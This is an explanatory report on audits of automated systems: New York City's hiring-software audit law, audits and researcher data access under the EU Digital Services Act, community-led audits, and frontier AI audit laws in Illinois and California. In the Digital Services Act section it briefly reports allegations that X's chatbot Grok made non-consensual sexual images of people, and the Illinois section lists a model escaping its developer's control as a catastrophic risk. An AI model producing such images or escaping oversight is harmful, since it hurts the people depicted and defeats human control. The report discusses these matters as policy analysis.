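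The students found no audit for about 95% of employers, but the study cannot show how many of these were breaking the law. There are several possible reasons for a missing audit, and an outsider cannot tell which applies. The employer may not use hiring software, or may give the software's score too little weight for the law to apply. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the audit somewhere that a student could not find in half an hour, or it may have an audit and be hiding it. Employers can also send notices by email, which the students would have missed because they never submitted applications.

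Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law, because they do not know how many employers it covers. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, based on how much weight it gives a score in hiring, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not the kind the law covers.

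The sample leans towards professional jobs, and the students searched only a few months after enforcement began. But a longer search did not find many more employers. Gerchick and colleagues looked for every audit published from July 2023 to early November 2024, which took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. They found 44 reports, some covering several tools or jobs, for a total of 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Not all such software scores people, and not all of these companies hire in New York, so the gap does not show how many broke the law either. It does suggest that much automated screening happens without a published audit.

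Some employers may have responded to the law by giving up the software. One told Wright and colleagues that it uses such tools elsewhere but has stopped using them for jobs in New York City. This may be the strongest effect the law has had on deployers' decisions, but nobody knows how common it is.

### Auditors without data

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists between July and December 2023. Most liked the law's aims but thought it worked badly. One compared it to a first pancake, meaning a flawed attempt that has to come before better ones.

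Auditors repeatedly had trouble getting data. The law binds employers, but the vendor that built the tool often holds the data the auditor needs and has no duty to hand it over. One auditor described vendors as the only real adversary and said the audit team had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what it wanted. Others ran into non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers. The rules also give almost no guidance on which records to use, and the first auditor said anybody acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows that gave "stellar results".

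Some audits used guessed demographic data. The Department forbids auditors to infer race or sex from other information, but interviewees said people still did it, often from applicants' names. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because about half of Americans are female. An audit based on that assumption cannot show whether the tool rejects women more often than men.

The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some calculated the ratios and wrote the reports, while others prepared companies for an audit, advised them on fixing problems or certified that somebody else had done the audit properly. Two of those who prepared companies refused to call themselves auditors, because they thought an auditor should judge a system and not give advice about it. Another said that working closely with clients improved their data and therefore the audit. American law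 forbids financial auditors to sell certain other services to the companies they audit, but Local Law 144 has no explicit ban of that kind.

Groves and colleagues also heard that some employers had asked another department in their own company to do the audit and treated the result as independent. The city's rules exclude auditors who have an employment relationship with the employer, so these audits should not count. But the city has no list of approved auditors and does not require audit reports to be filed with it, so an official would have to come across such an audit and read it closely to notice the problem.

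### What the published audits contain

The 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected from employers contained 386 impact ratios, only nine of them below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that many tools on the market, and possibly most, have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, and it did not reply when the researchers asked about it. The tools in the collected reports may have been fair, and Wright and colleagues caution that none of this proves that employers hide bad results, but it is what one would expect if they did.

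In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, however, 53% of the 116 audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because a full audit can contain more than 20 ratios once the auditor has combined race and sex, so one can be low even when nearly all the others are high. Still, many employers and vendors evidently publish unflattering figures, which counts against the idea that they suppress every one.

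A more basic problem is that applicants often do not state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some of the people the tool had assessed, and auditors leave those people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference they could make. If *n* applicants from a group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* further applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between two extremes:

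*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ true rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

The lower bound on the left applies if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them all, and the upper bound on the right applies if it selected them all. If we add 20 applicants of unknown sex to the earlier example with 180 women, the women's rate could be between 36 ÷ 200 = 18% and 56 ÷ 200 = 28%. If the men's rate stays at 30%, the impact ratio could be between 0.60 and 0.93, so whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule depends on those 20 applicants.

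When Gerchick and colleagues applied this to the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the applicants with missing details are unlikely to all come from one group. If they resemble the applicants whose details are known, the figure falls to 28%. That still leaves a lot of uncertainty, yet some vendors present these audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases".

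Even a complete audit may contain little information about the employer that posts it. Employers can pool their data, and one that has never used the tool can rely entirely on data from other companies' applicants. An auditor may also use test data when there are too few real applicants. In at least one case, the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the scores did not reflect how the tool treats anyone.

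### A complaint system for people who cannot see the violation

The city mostly waits for complaints before it acts. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the Department's first two years of enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper summarises the findings, as does *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post by Timko and Schmidt on the blog of DCI Consulting, a firm that carries out these bias audits.

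The Department checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the auditor's independence, the data, or how the company had posted its results. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. The Department had also chosen the 32 companies from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so its review could not catch employers that had published nothing.

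State auditors also tested how the city receives complaints by calling 311, its general information line, to report problems with hiring software. Three quarters of the calls never reached the Department. In one case, the person who answered told the caller to take the complaint to the employer.

Better-trained operators would fix only part of this, because rejected applicants get a polite email or no answer and cannot tell whether a person or a program made the decision. A tenant whose heating fails, by comparison, knows what is wrong and whom to blame. The Department asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, any notice they received and an explanation of the suspected violation. Most of these details come from the audit and notice that employers are supposed to post, so applicants have nothing to report when an employer commits the worse violation of posting neither.

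Even an applicant who suspects something would need to know how much weight the employer gave the score, because that determines whether the law applies. She also has little reason to complain, because if she wins, the city collects a fine and the employer commissions an audit, but she does not get an interview. If she complains of discrimination, the Department passes her case to the city's Commission on Human Rights, which enforces a different law. Unsurprisingly, the number of complaints was, in Timko and Schmidt's words, "extremely low", and it is almost useless for estimating how many employers break the law.

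An alternative is for the Department to look for violations itself. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to do so, but the Comptroller concluded that it can. The Comptroller seems to be right. The statute lets the city's lawyers start proceedings and does not list a complaint as a condition, and the Department's commissioner can issue subpoenas. The state auditors suggested places to start, such as employers and vendors that already appear in federal discrimination cases.

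The Department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The lack of evidence is a weak defence because the Department had declined to look for any. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, promising clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints and more help from technical staff. But it refused to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the state auditors had found.

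The Department has since gained a new commissioner, more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to companies. The commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Automated decision-making is among his priorities, and WilmerHale advises companies to make a list of their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the city's AI strategy, which Levine set out in autumn 2026, emphasises enforcing existing laws. Enforcement of Local Law 144 would be new. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under it in 2025, and in August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still presented the Comptroller's audit as the development that employers in the city should know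 about.

A more active Department could find employers that use software as their main criterion and publish nothing. It could not act against a company that gives the score slightly less weight, or one that publishes a very poor impact ratio. Wright and colleagues would therefore define the covered tools by their purpose, requiring an audit of any software that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the score. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to file every audit with the city for publication on one website. With both changes, anyone who knew that an employer used such software could check whether it had complied.

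### Published ratios as evidence in court

Defenders of the law do not expect the audit alone to stop a biased tool. One of the auditors in *Auditing Work* argued that a published report can support a lawsuit or an investigation by another regulator. The law explicitly leaves applicants free to sue under other laws, and claims of adverse impact usually start from a statistical disparity. Under Local Law 144, a rejected applicant can, in principle, download the employer's figures before hiring a lawyer. Normally, she would have only her own rejection as evidence and would have to persuade a court to make the employer hand over the figures.

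Another auditor replied that an injured job seeker would face an impossible burden of proof when complaining to the city. "Impossible" may overstate the burden in a lawsuit, but the job seeker would still have to prove much more than the posted ratio shows. The ratio may come from other companies' applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues could not tell from 62% of the audits which jobs the tool was for. The employer can also defend a selection method that has an adverse impact if it can justify the method.

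There is little sign so far that the ratios have made a difference in court. The two best-known cases about hiring software did not depend on them. In 2023, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled with the tutoring company iTutorGroup for $365,000 over software that automatically rejected older applicants, but the New York audits do not cover age. In Mobley v. Workday, a rejected applicant sued a software vendor before the city started enforcing the law.

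If published ratios do become useful to plaintiffs, employers will have more reason not to publish them. Wright and colleagues suspect that some lawyers already advise clients to risk the city's fine, because publishing a low ratio could help a plaintiff win a much larger sum. They raise the possibility of a safe harbour, a rule that would protect employers from liability over the audits they publish. That would probably produce more audits, but rejected applicants would lose the main use they could make of them.

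## Audits and outside research under the EU Digital Services Act

Auditors in New York often struggled to get data from software vendors, and employers did not have to act on a bad result. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms, addresses both problems, at least on paper. A very large platform must give its auditor access to its data and premises and respond in writing to the auditor's recommendations.

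These duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services include ones run by Meta, Google, TikTok and X, and the shopping sites AliExpress and Temu. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the European Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026. Many of these services use recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products each person sees, and moderation systems, which find posts to remove or hide. These systems also affect people without accounts, such as a woman whose face appears in a fake nude image that others share.

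Each company must assess every year what "systemic risks" its service creates, including through its algorithms, and take measures to reduce them. The Act lists the spread of illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, children and health. An outside auditor paid by the company, researchers with access to its data, and the Commission can then check the company's work. The Commission can also impose fines.

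### The yearly audit

Article 37 of the DSA requires an independent audit at least once a year. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The platform chooses the audit firm, which must have no conflict of interest and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on the platform's compliance with each of its duties under the Act.

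An auditor who finds a breach must recommend how to end it and by when. The platform, whose algorithms keep running throughout the process, then has a month to adopt the recommendations, or to explain why it will not and what it will do instead. It must later publish the audit, its own risk assessment and its response, though it may remove confidential details.

Affected people have no role in these audits. The auditor must list any outsiders it consulted, but does not have to consult any. Hartmann and colleagues use the term "third-party audit" only when the auditor has no contract with the company, which would exclude these audits.

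Three of the world's largest accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, published in 2024. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act’s first risk assessments* points out that many of the auditors already had business relationships with the platforms.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the audit opinions from the first two rounds. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in the audit system looking good, but its figures are not especially flattering.

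| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines audited | 19 | 23 |
| Opinions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Opinions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

The last two rows are consistent because one failed duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative. The public therefore learns very little from a negative overall opinion, since a platform that sends some notices late can get the same one as a platform that has hardly assessed its risks.

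The percentages for individual services can also mislead. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative opinion in 2024 but had the highest share of negative opinions in 2025, with the same auditor. The change may partly reflect how KPMG counted the opinions. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the Act, and KPMG counted it once for every duty within that article.

Compliance seems to have improved most for recommender systems. Platforms must explain in plain language the main factors that determine what people see, and must offer at least one version that does not profile them. Auditors gave negative opinions on 13% to 25% of these duties in 2024 and on none in 2025. But many platforms still did not properly explain how much weight each factor gets, which a user would need to know to understand why she sees so many videos about dieting.

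### What the auditors checked

Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that most auditors checked only whether the platform had a documented process and had matched each risk with a measure against it. A positive audit opinion on systemic risk therefore does not mean that the risk is low.

A platform must assess the risks of any new feature likely to have a critical impact before launching it. In at least three audits, the auditor recommended a clearer internal policy on when these assessments are needed. None of those auditors named a feature that the platform should have assessed but had not, because they would have had to decide for themselves what counts as critical.

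Auditors have a reasonable excuse, since the Act does not define how much risk is too much and in 2024 they had no earlier practice to follow. But the problem also appears with simpler duties. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares eight platforms popular with influencers on the duty to let users declare that a post is advertising. The auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour, and every platform passed.

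Auditors also withheld opinions on some of the most contested questions. The European Contact Group, an association of large accounting firms, advises its members in many cases not to give an opinion on a platform's compliance with a duty if the Commission is already investigating it, because the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no opinion on their main risk duties because of Commission investigations.

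The association's reason is weak, because auditors give opinions on the evidence they have and the Commission can reach a different conclusion. The practice also means that auditors scrutinize a platform under suspicion less than one that nobody suspects.

### How X replaced a critical auditor

FTI Consulting did not follow that advice. It gave negative opinions on X's handling of systemic risk, the only ones any platform received in the first round, although the Commission had been investigating X since December 2023. According to Albert, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation and advertising contributed to the risks. X said it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but did not produce it.

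FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving some borderline posts online while showing them to fewer people. X had treated the policy only as a protection, but FTI expected X to also consider whether leaving the posts up created a risk.

X refused to carry out these recommendations, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. It then hired another firm, BDO, which belongs to the European Contact Group and gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. KPMG counted no negative opinions on individual duties for X in 2025. BDO's overall opinion was still negative because of the number of open investigations, but the latest audit no longer included FTI's specific criticisms.

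Changing auditors is legal, and some EU audit rules require it to protect independence. Still, the case shows what a company gains from choosing its own auditor. A regulator could remove that advantage by choosing the firm and billing the platform, so the public would not have to pay.

A platform can also keep a critical auditor and ignore its findings. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in the third round, in late 2026, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running. Pornhub again refused to check the age of all visitors, arguing that this would drive them to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected this argument but could only state its disagreement.

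Platforms can be evasive in their risk assessments. X is under investigation over sexual images that its chatbot, Grok, allegedly made of people without their consent. Scott and Jahangir found that X acknowledges the danger of such images in its 2026 assessment but treats them mostly as something people make elsewhere and bring to the platform.

### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from a platform. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains both. The regulator supervises most of the very large platforms because they have their EU headquarters in Ireland.

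Researchers, including staff of non-profit organisations as well as academics, can apply directly to a platform for data that is already public, such as posts and their view counts. A regulator must first approve, or "vet", researchers who want internal data, which might show how a platform profiles its users or what happened when it tested a change to its algorithm. The vetting procedure has been running since October 2025, when a delegated act, a detailed regulation by the Commission, came into force.

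To get internal data, researchers must:

- belong to a research organisation such as a university, and be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose who funds the work;
- study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them;
- show that they need the data they ask for and can keep it secure;
- publish their results free of charge.

The regulator in the platform's home country makes the final decision and sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it does not have the data, or if handing the data over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

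By May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests for internal data under this right and none had obtained access, according to a Commission official cited in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reports that there was still no approved application in September.

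Weller's talk suggests several reasons. Regulators examine each application closely and send it back several times, and a study of three platforms needs three applications. Researchers also have to guess what data exists, because the catalogues that platforms must publish are still superficial. Some of these problems may ease as regulators and applicants gain experience, and the Commission official said the process was improving.

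Platforms create other obstacles. They told the Commission that their data was too sensitive to entrust to researchers, although some of them sell the same data. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the Act nor the delegated act defines "data". Platforms use this gap to offer figures that they have already selected, aggregated and anonymised, which don't help a researcher who wants to read the messages that moderators saw.

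Public data should be easier to get, but many applications for it have also failed or are still pending. Platforms disagree with researchers about which data is public, and each platform has its own application process. In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, partly over researchers' access to public data. It found that X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, including with automated tools (scraping), and that X's application process put unnecessary barriers in their way.

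In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for ending its violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The decision established that a platform can face a heavy penalty for obstructing researchers, but it came two years after the Commission opened its investigation, and many research grants are shorter than that.

Affected people cannot use Article 40 themselves. Parents who suspect an app is harming their children would have to persuade a university researcher to apply, and that researcher would have to frame the question as one of systemic risk. The findings would at least be public, so the parents could use them in a complaint or lawsuit.

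### What the Commission can do

Of the three outsiders, only the Commission can force a very large platform to change. It can demand information, open an investigation and issue preliminary findings. If it then decides the platform broke the Act, it can order changes and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. A platform can avoid a fine by offering commitments, which become legally binding once the Commission accepts them.

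KPMG counted 58 requests for information by January 2026, which had led to 15 investigations. Only three of these had ended, two with commitments and one with the fine against X. The pace has since increased. Scott (2026) reports in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* that fines now total €870 million, 86% of it imposed on AliExpress and Temu.

The fines have mostly concerned matters with fairly clear standards, such as the sale of illegal products or missing information about advertisers. Cases about recommender systems are slower. In July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram break the Act through addictive design, including endless scrolling and personalised recommendations (MediaPost, *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act*, 2026). It has not yet made a final decision or fined Meta over this.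 When the Commission fined X in December 2025, it had still not decided, after two years, whether X had handled its systemic risks properly. Albert attributes the caution partly to the complexity of the rules and partly to the expected reaction from American technology companies and the Trump administration.

The Commission can act quickly when a platform has skipped a clear step. In 2024, without first assessing the risks, TikTok launched a programme in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission threatened to suspend the programme, and TikTok withdrew it from the EU. The duty to assess risks before launch gave the Commission the power to stop the programme, but users had no way to make the Commission use that power.

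### Complaints and dispute bodies

Anyone may report illegal content to a platform, with or without an account. A person whose report is rejected, whose post is removed or whose account is suspended can challenge the decision through the platform's free internal complaint system. The platform may not leave the decision on the complaint entirely to software.

If that fails, she can choose an out-of-court dispute settlement body. These are independent organisations that national regulators certify to review platforms' decisions. Users pay nothing or a small fee, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The body normally has 90 days to decide.

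This arrangement allocates costs better than most do, but the dispute body cannot impose its decision. A platform must engage with the procedure in good faith but may still refuse to restore the post. In Arnstein's terms, the platform keeps the right to decide even though the user gets an independent hearing.

Users must also know that the dispute body exists. When a platform decides on a report of illegal content, it has to notify the person who made the report and explain how to challenge the decision. In KPMG's study, platforms failed this duty most often, with negative opinions in 43% of the 2025 audits, up from 15% a year earlier. Many of their standard messages did not mention dispute bodies. Auditors gave negative opinions on the dispute procedure itself in only 5% to 10% of audits, but they were checking whether platforms had a procedure, not how often users win or whether platforms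 then comply.

In December 2026 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta to simplify its reporting tools and give users more ways to challenge moderation decisions, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026). The Commission is also reviewing how complaint systems and dispute bodies work across the EU, as part of an evaluation of the whole Act. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a call for public comments on 4 December. Scott notes that people have six weeks to respond, over the Christmas holidays.

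Users can also complain to their national regulator that a platform has broken the Act, and the regulator passes the case on to the platform's home country if necessary. Only users of the service and organisations acting for them have this right, whereas the AI Act lets any person complain. However, complainants under the DSA have a right to be heard and to learn how their case is progressing.

X went to court in Ireland to argue that the regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was exceeding its powers in how it handled user complaints. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026) reports that X lost in October. According to Irish Legal News' *High Court*, the court also lifted a stay on the regulator's investigation into suspected breaches of the Act. X's legal challenge had therefore suspended the investigation, an effect that a user's complaint does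 not have.

A user can authorise a non-profit organisation to act for her, and platforms must give priority to complaints from such organisations. An organisation that handles hundreds of similar complaints can notice a pattern that no single user would see. But internal complaints and dispute bodies deal with decisions about particular posts and accounts. A teenager can appeal when Instagram deletes her photograph, but not when its algorithm shows her one diet video after another. For that she would have to turn to regulators or possibly a court, though Peers writes that EU case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can sue platforms for breaking the Act.

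### The missing right in the AI Act

Hartmann and colleagues compared the DSA with the AI Act and found nothing in the AI Act like the DSA's Article 40. A researcher who suspects that a recommender system on TikTok discriminates against migrants can at least apply for the data under Article 40, but the AI Act gives her no such right if she suspects the same of software that scores welfare claimants.

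They argue that this matters because, under the AI Act, the developers of most high-risk systems that assess people confirm for themselves that their systems meet the requirements, on the theory that they understand them best. These internal checks mainly test whether the company has followed the rules, while outsiders look for harm and have repeatedly found it. Journalists showed that Rotterdam's welfare fraud software often flagged immigrants, and researchers exposed problems in an Austrian system that assessed job seekers.

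Hartmann and colleagues add that outsiders can learn only a limited amount by giving a system inputs and observing its outputs. Finding the cause of a bias often requires the training data or the model itself. Hartmann and colleagues therefore want the AI Act to give researchers and civil society groups access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems. They also want the DSA to open internal platform data to non-profit groups and investigative journalists, who can currently get it only if they belong to a research organisation.

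The investigations in Rotterdam and Austria are the strongest evidence for their view, but they also complicate it, because the investigators succeeded without a right like Article 40. Without such a right, however, investigators depend on what an organisation chooses or is otherwise obliged to release, and nobody can count the systems that went unexamined because an organisation released nothing. The experience of 2026 also raises a practical doubt about copying Article 40 into the AI Act, which would not achieve much if nearly a year of applications under the DSA produced no access to internal data. A useful version would need binding deadlines for regulators and a definition of the data that companies must provide.

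### Audits that affected people help to run

Some groups audit systems without waiting to be given access. The Eticas Foundation, a non-profit organisation that audits algorithms, works with the people a system affects to choose the system, decide what to test and collect the evidence. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, describes the method. The GDPR helps because it entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. If enough people request and pool their data, an auditor may be able to test a system without its owner's help.

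One of Eticas's audits examined RisCanvi, software that estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. There was almost no public data on how it worked or what results it produced. Eticas worked with Iridia, an organisation that defends prisoners' rights, which identified the people to interview, gained their trust and conducted the interviews. The interviewees were prisoners, prison staff, lawyers and other professionals around the prison system, and a person who validated the software's results. Eticas then used substitute data to test statistically how well the system predicted reoffending.

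Galdon-Clavell and colleagues call the system's results dubious. The interviews showed, as statistics alone would not have, that prisoners, whose lives the scores affected most, were the least likely to know that the system existed. Staff who entered the data did not know how it produced a score and did not feel able to contradict it. Human review provides little protection if reviewers do not dare to disagree with the software.

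Galdon-Clavell and colleagues do not report that the Catalan authorities changed RisCanvi in response. They write that community-led audits tend to have more effect when the partners plan the next step from the start, such as a lawsuit or a campaign for a new law. This kind of audit can be done without permission, but it does not oblige anyone to reply.

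## Outside audits of the largest AI developers in Illinois and California

Eticas could audit the Catalan prison software without permission, but nobody had to respond to its findings. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, will compel the companies that train the largest AI models to cooperate with audits. From 2028, they must hire an outside auditor every year and publish a version of the auditor's report. California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on such companies, but not a yearly audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

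State laws call the largest AI developers, including the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, frontier developers. Their duties under these laws mostly concern catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon that an AI model helped to design. Almost anybody could be a victim, so the affected party is the public as a whole rather than a group such as rejected job applicants. But under the Illinois Act, no member of the public can start or contest an audit.

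### What the Illinois auditor checks

The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines these as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Later fine-tuning counts towards the computing total. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets both conditions, whichever is later.

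Each of these companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act lists ten matters that the framework must describe, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles the risks of models its own staff use.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with this part of the Act, largely by comparing the developer's conduct with the framework it wrote. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test each new model for its ability to help design a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if the model scores above 60%. An auditor can report that the developer skipped the test or left out the safeguards. But the Act gives the auditor no standard for deciding that the threshold should have been 40%,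 because it sets no limit on risk and leaves the thresholds to the developer.

An audit is therefore riskier for a developer with a detailed framework than for one with a vague framework, which creates a perverse incentive to be vague. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Still, the Act improves on a voluntary promise, because a large frontier developer that breaks its published framework can face a civil penalty. Ovadya and colleagues asked whether an organisation can legally bind itself, and in Illinois a large frontier developer does so by publishing a framework.

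The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A frontier model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight of the model;
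- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

Most of the harms described in the previous sections fall outside this definition. It does not cover software that wrongly cuts 10,000 people off welfare, or a chatbot that encourages many teenagers to self-harm in separate conversations. An auditor could therefore find a developer fully compliant without examining either kind of harm.

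### The auditor's access and independence

New York's auditors often had to persuade software vendors to share data, but in Illinois the auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not mention staff interviews or tests on the models, so an auditor who wants either may have to negotiate.

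The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but may not make the fee depend on the result.

These rules prevent the crudest forms of bias, but the developer still chooses the auditor. The developer can keep the same firm indefinitely, whereas a platform under the EU's Digital Services Act must change auditors after ten years. It can also replace a critical firm with a gentler one, as the platform X did. The ban on paying for a good result does little to prevent this, because an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient even if this year's contract doesn't reward it.

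The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", any material deviations and the reasons for them, and how the audit was done. It must also contain a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. The lead auditor signs it. The auditor may recommend improvements, but the developer does not have to adopt them or explain why it has not. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must do one or the other.

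Developers also don't have to wait for the audit before releasing a new model. They only have to publish a "transparency report" on the model, with a summary of their risk assessments, by the time they release it. A developer could release a model in February and learn in December that the auditor thinks the release broke the developer's own rules.

### Redactions and penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It may remove what it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information.

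The Attorney General also receives the redacted copy, as does the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. If either requests the report, the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. This is the weakest point of the procedure, because the official who must decide whether to sue may be unable to read the most important passages, and the company that would be sued chooses what to remove. The Act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps during a lawsuit.

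Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A developer can be penalized for skipping the audit, failing to publish the report, making a false statement about its risks or breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The maximum fine for the same company under the Digital Services Act, 6% of revenue, would be $30 million.

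The Act does not mention any power to order a model's withdrawal or delay its release. It does forbid large frontier developers to operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a yearly disclosure statement and paying a fee, but the statement covers details such as the company's addresses and main owners. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

### California's voluntary audits

By contrast, California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026, expressly does not require any developer or deployer to undergo an audit. Its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, describes it as a voluntary framework in a California Senate press release.

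By 2028 California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess the risks of AI. A company may hire one of them, a different auditor or none. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the recognised auditors must report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods and changes in their funding, but they do not have to report what they found at the companies they assessed.

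SB 813 also specifies who will help write the criteria. The agency must convene working groups that include "engineers from AI companies that are competitors and AI safety experts". Labour, consumer protection and civil society organisations are on a separate list of bodies that the agency consults "as appropriate". It need only consult "any of" the listed bodies, so it could consult only companies and auditors. The EU's data protection law has the same weakness in its duty to seek people's views "where appropriate".

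The agency can invite a union into a working group, but only the engineers and safety experts have guaranteed places. Leaving unions without a guaranteed place is harder to justify in California than it would be in Illinois, because SB 813's auditors may assess AI systems of any kind, including hiring software, and not just catastrophic risks.

The law's most direct effect on affected people may come in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that an early version would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified. An injured person normally has to prove that the company was careless. Under the presumption, the court would have assumed that a certified company was careful unless the injured person produced enough evidence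 to show otherwise. Many claims could have failed because of a certificate that the developer had paid for.

The enacted wording is much better for injured people, though it still favours the developer. It makes the existence of an audit relevant but does not mention the audit's findings or the absence of one. A developer can cite the audit as a sign of care, but the plaintiff has to obtain the report to see whether it was favourable.

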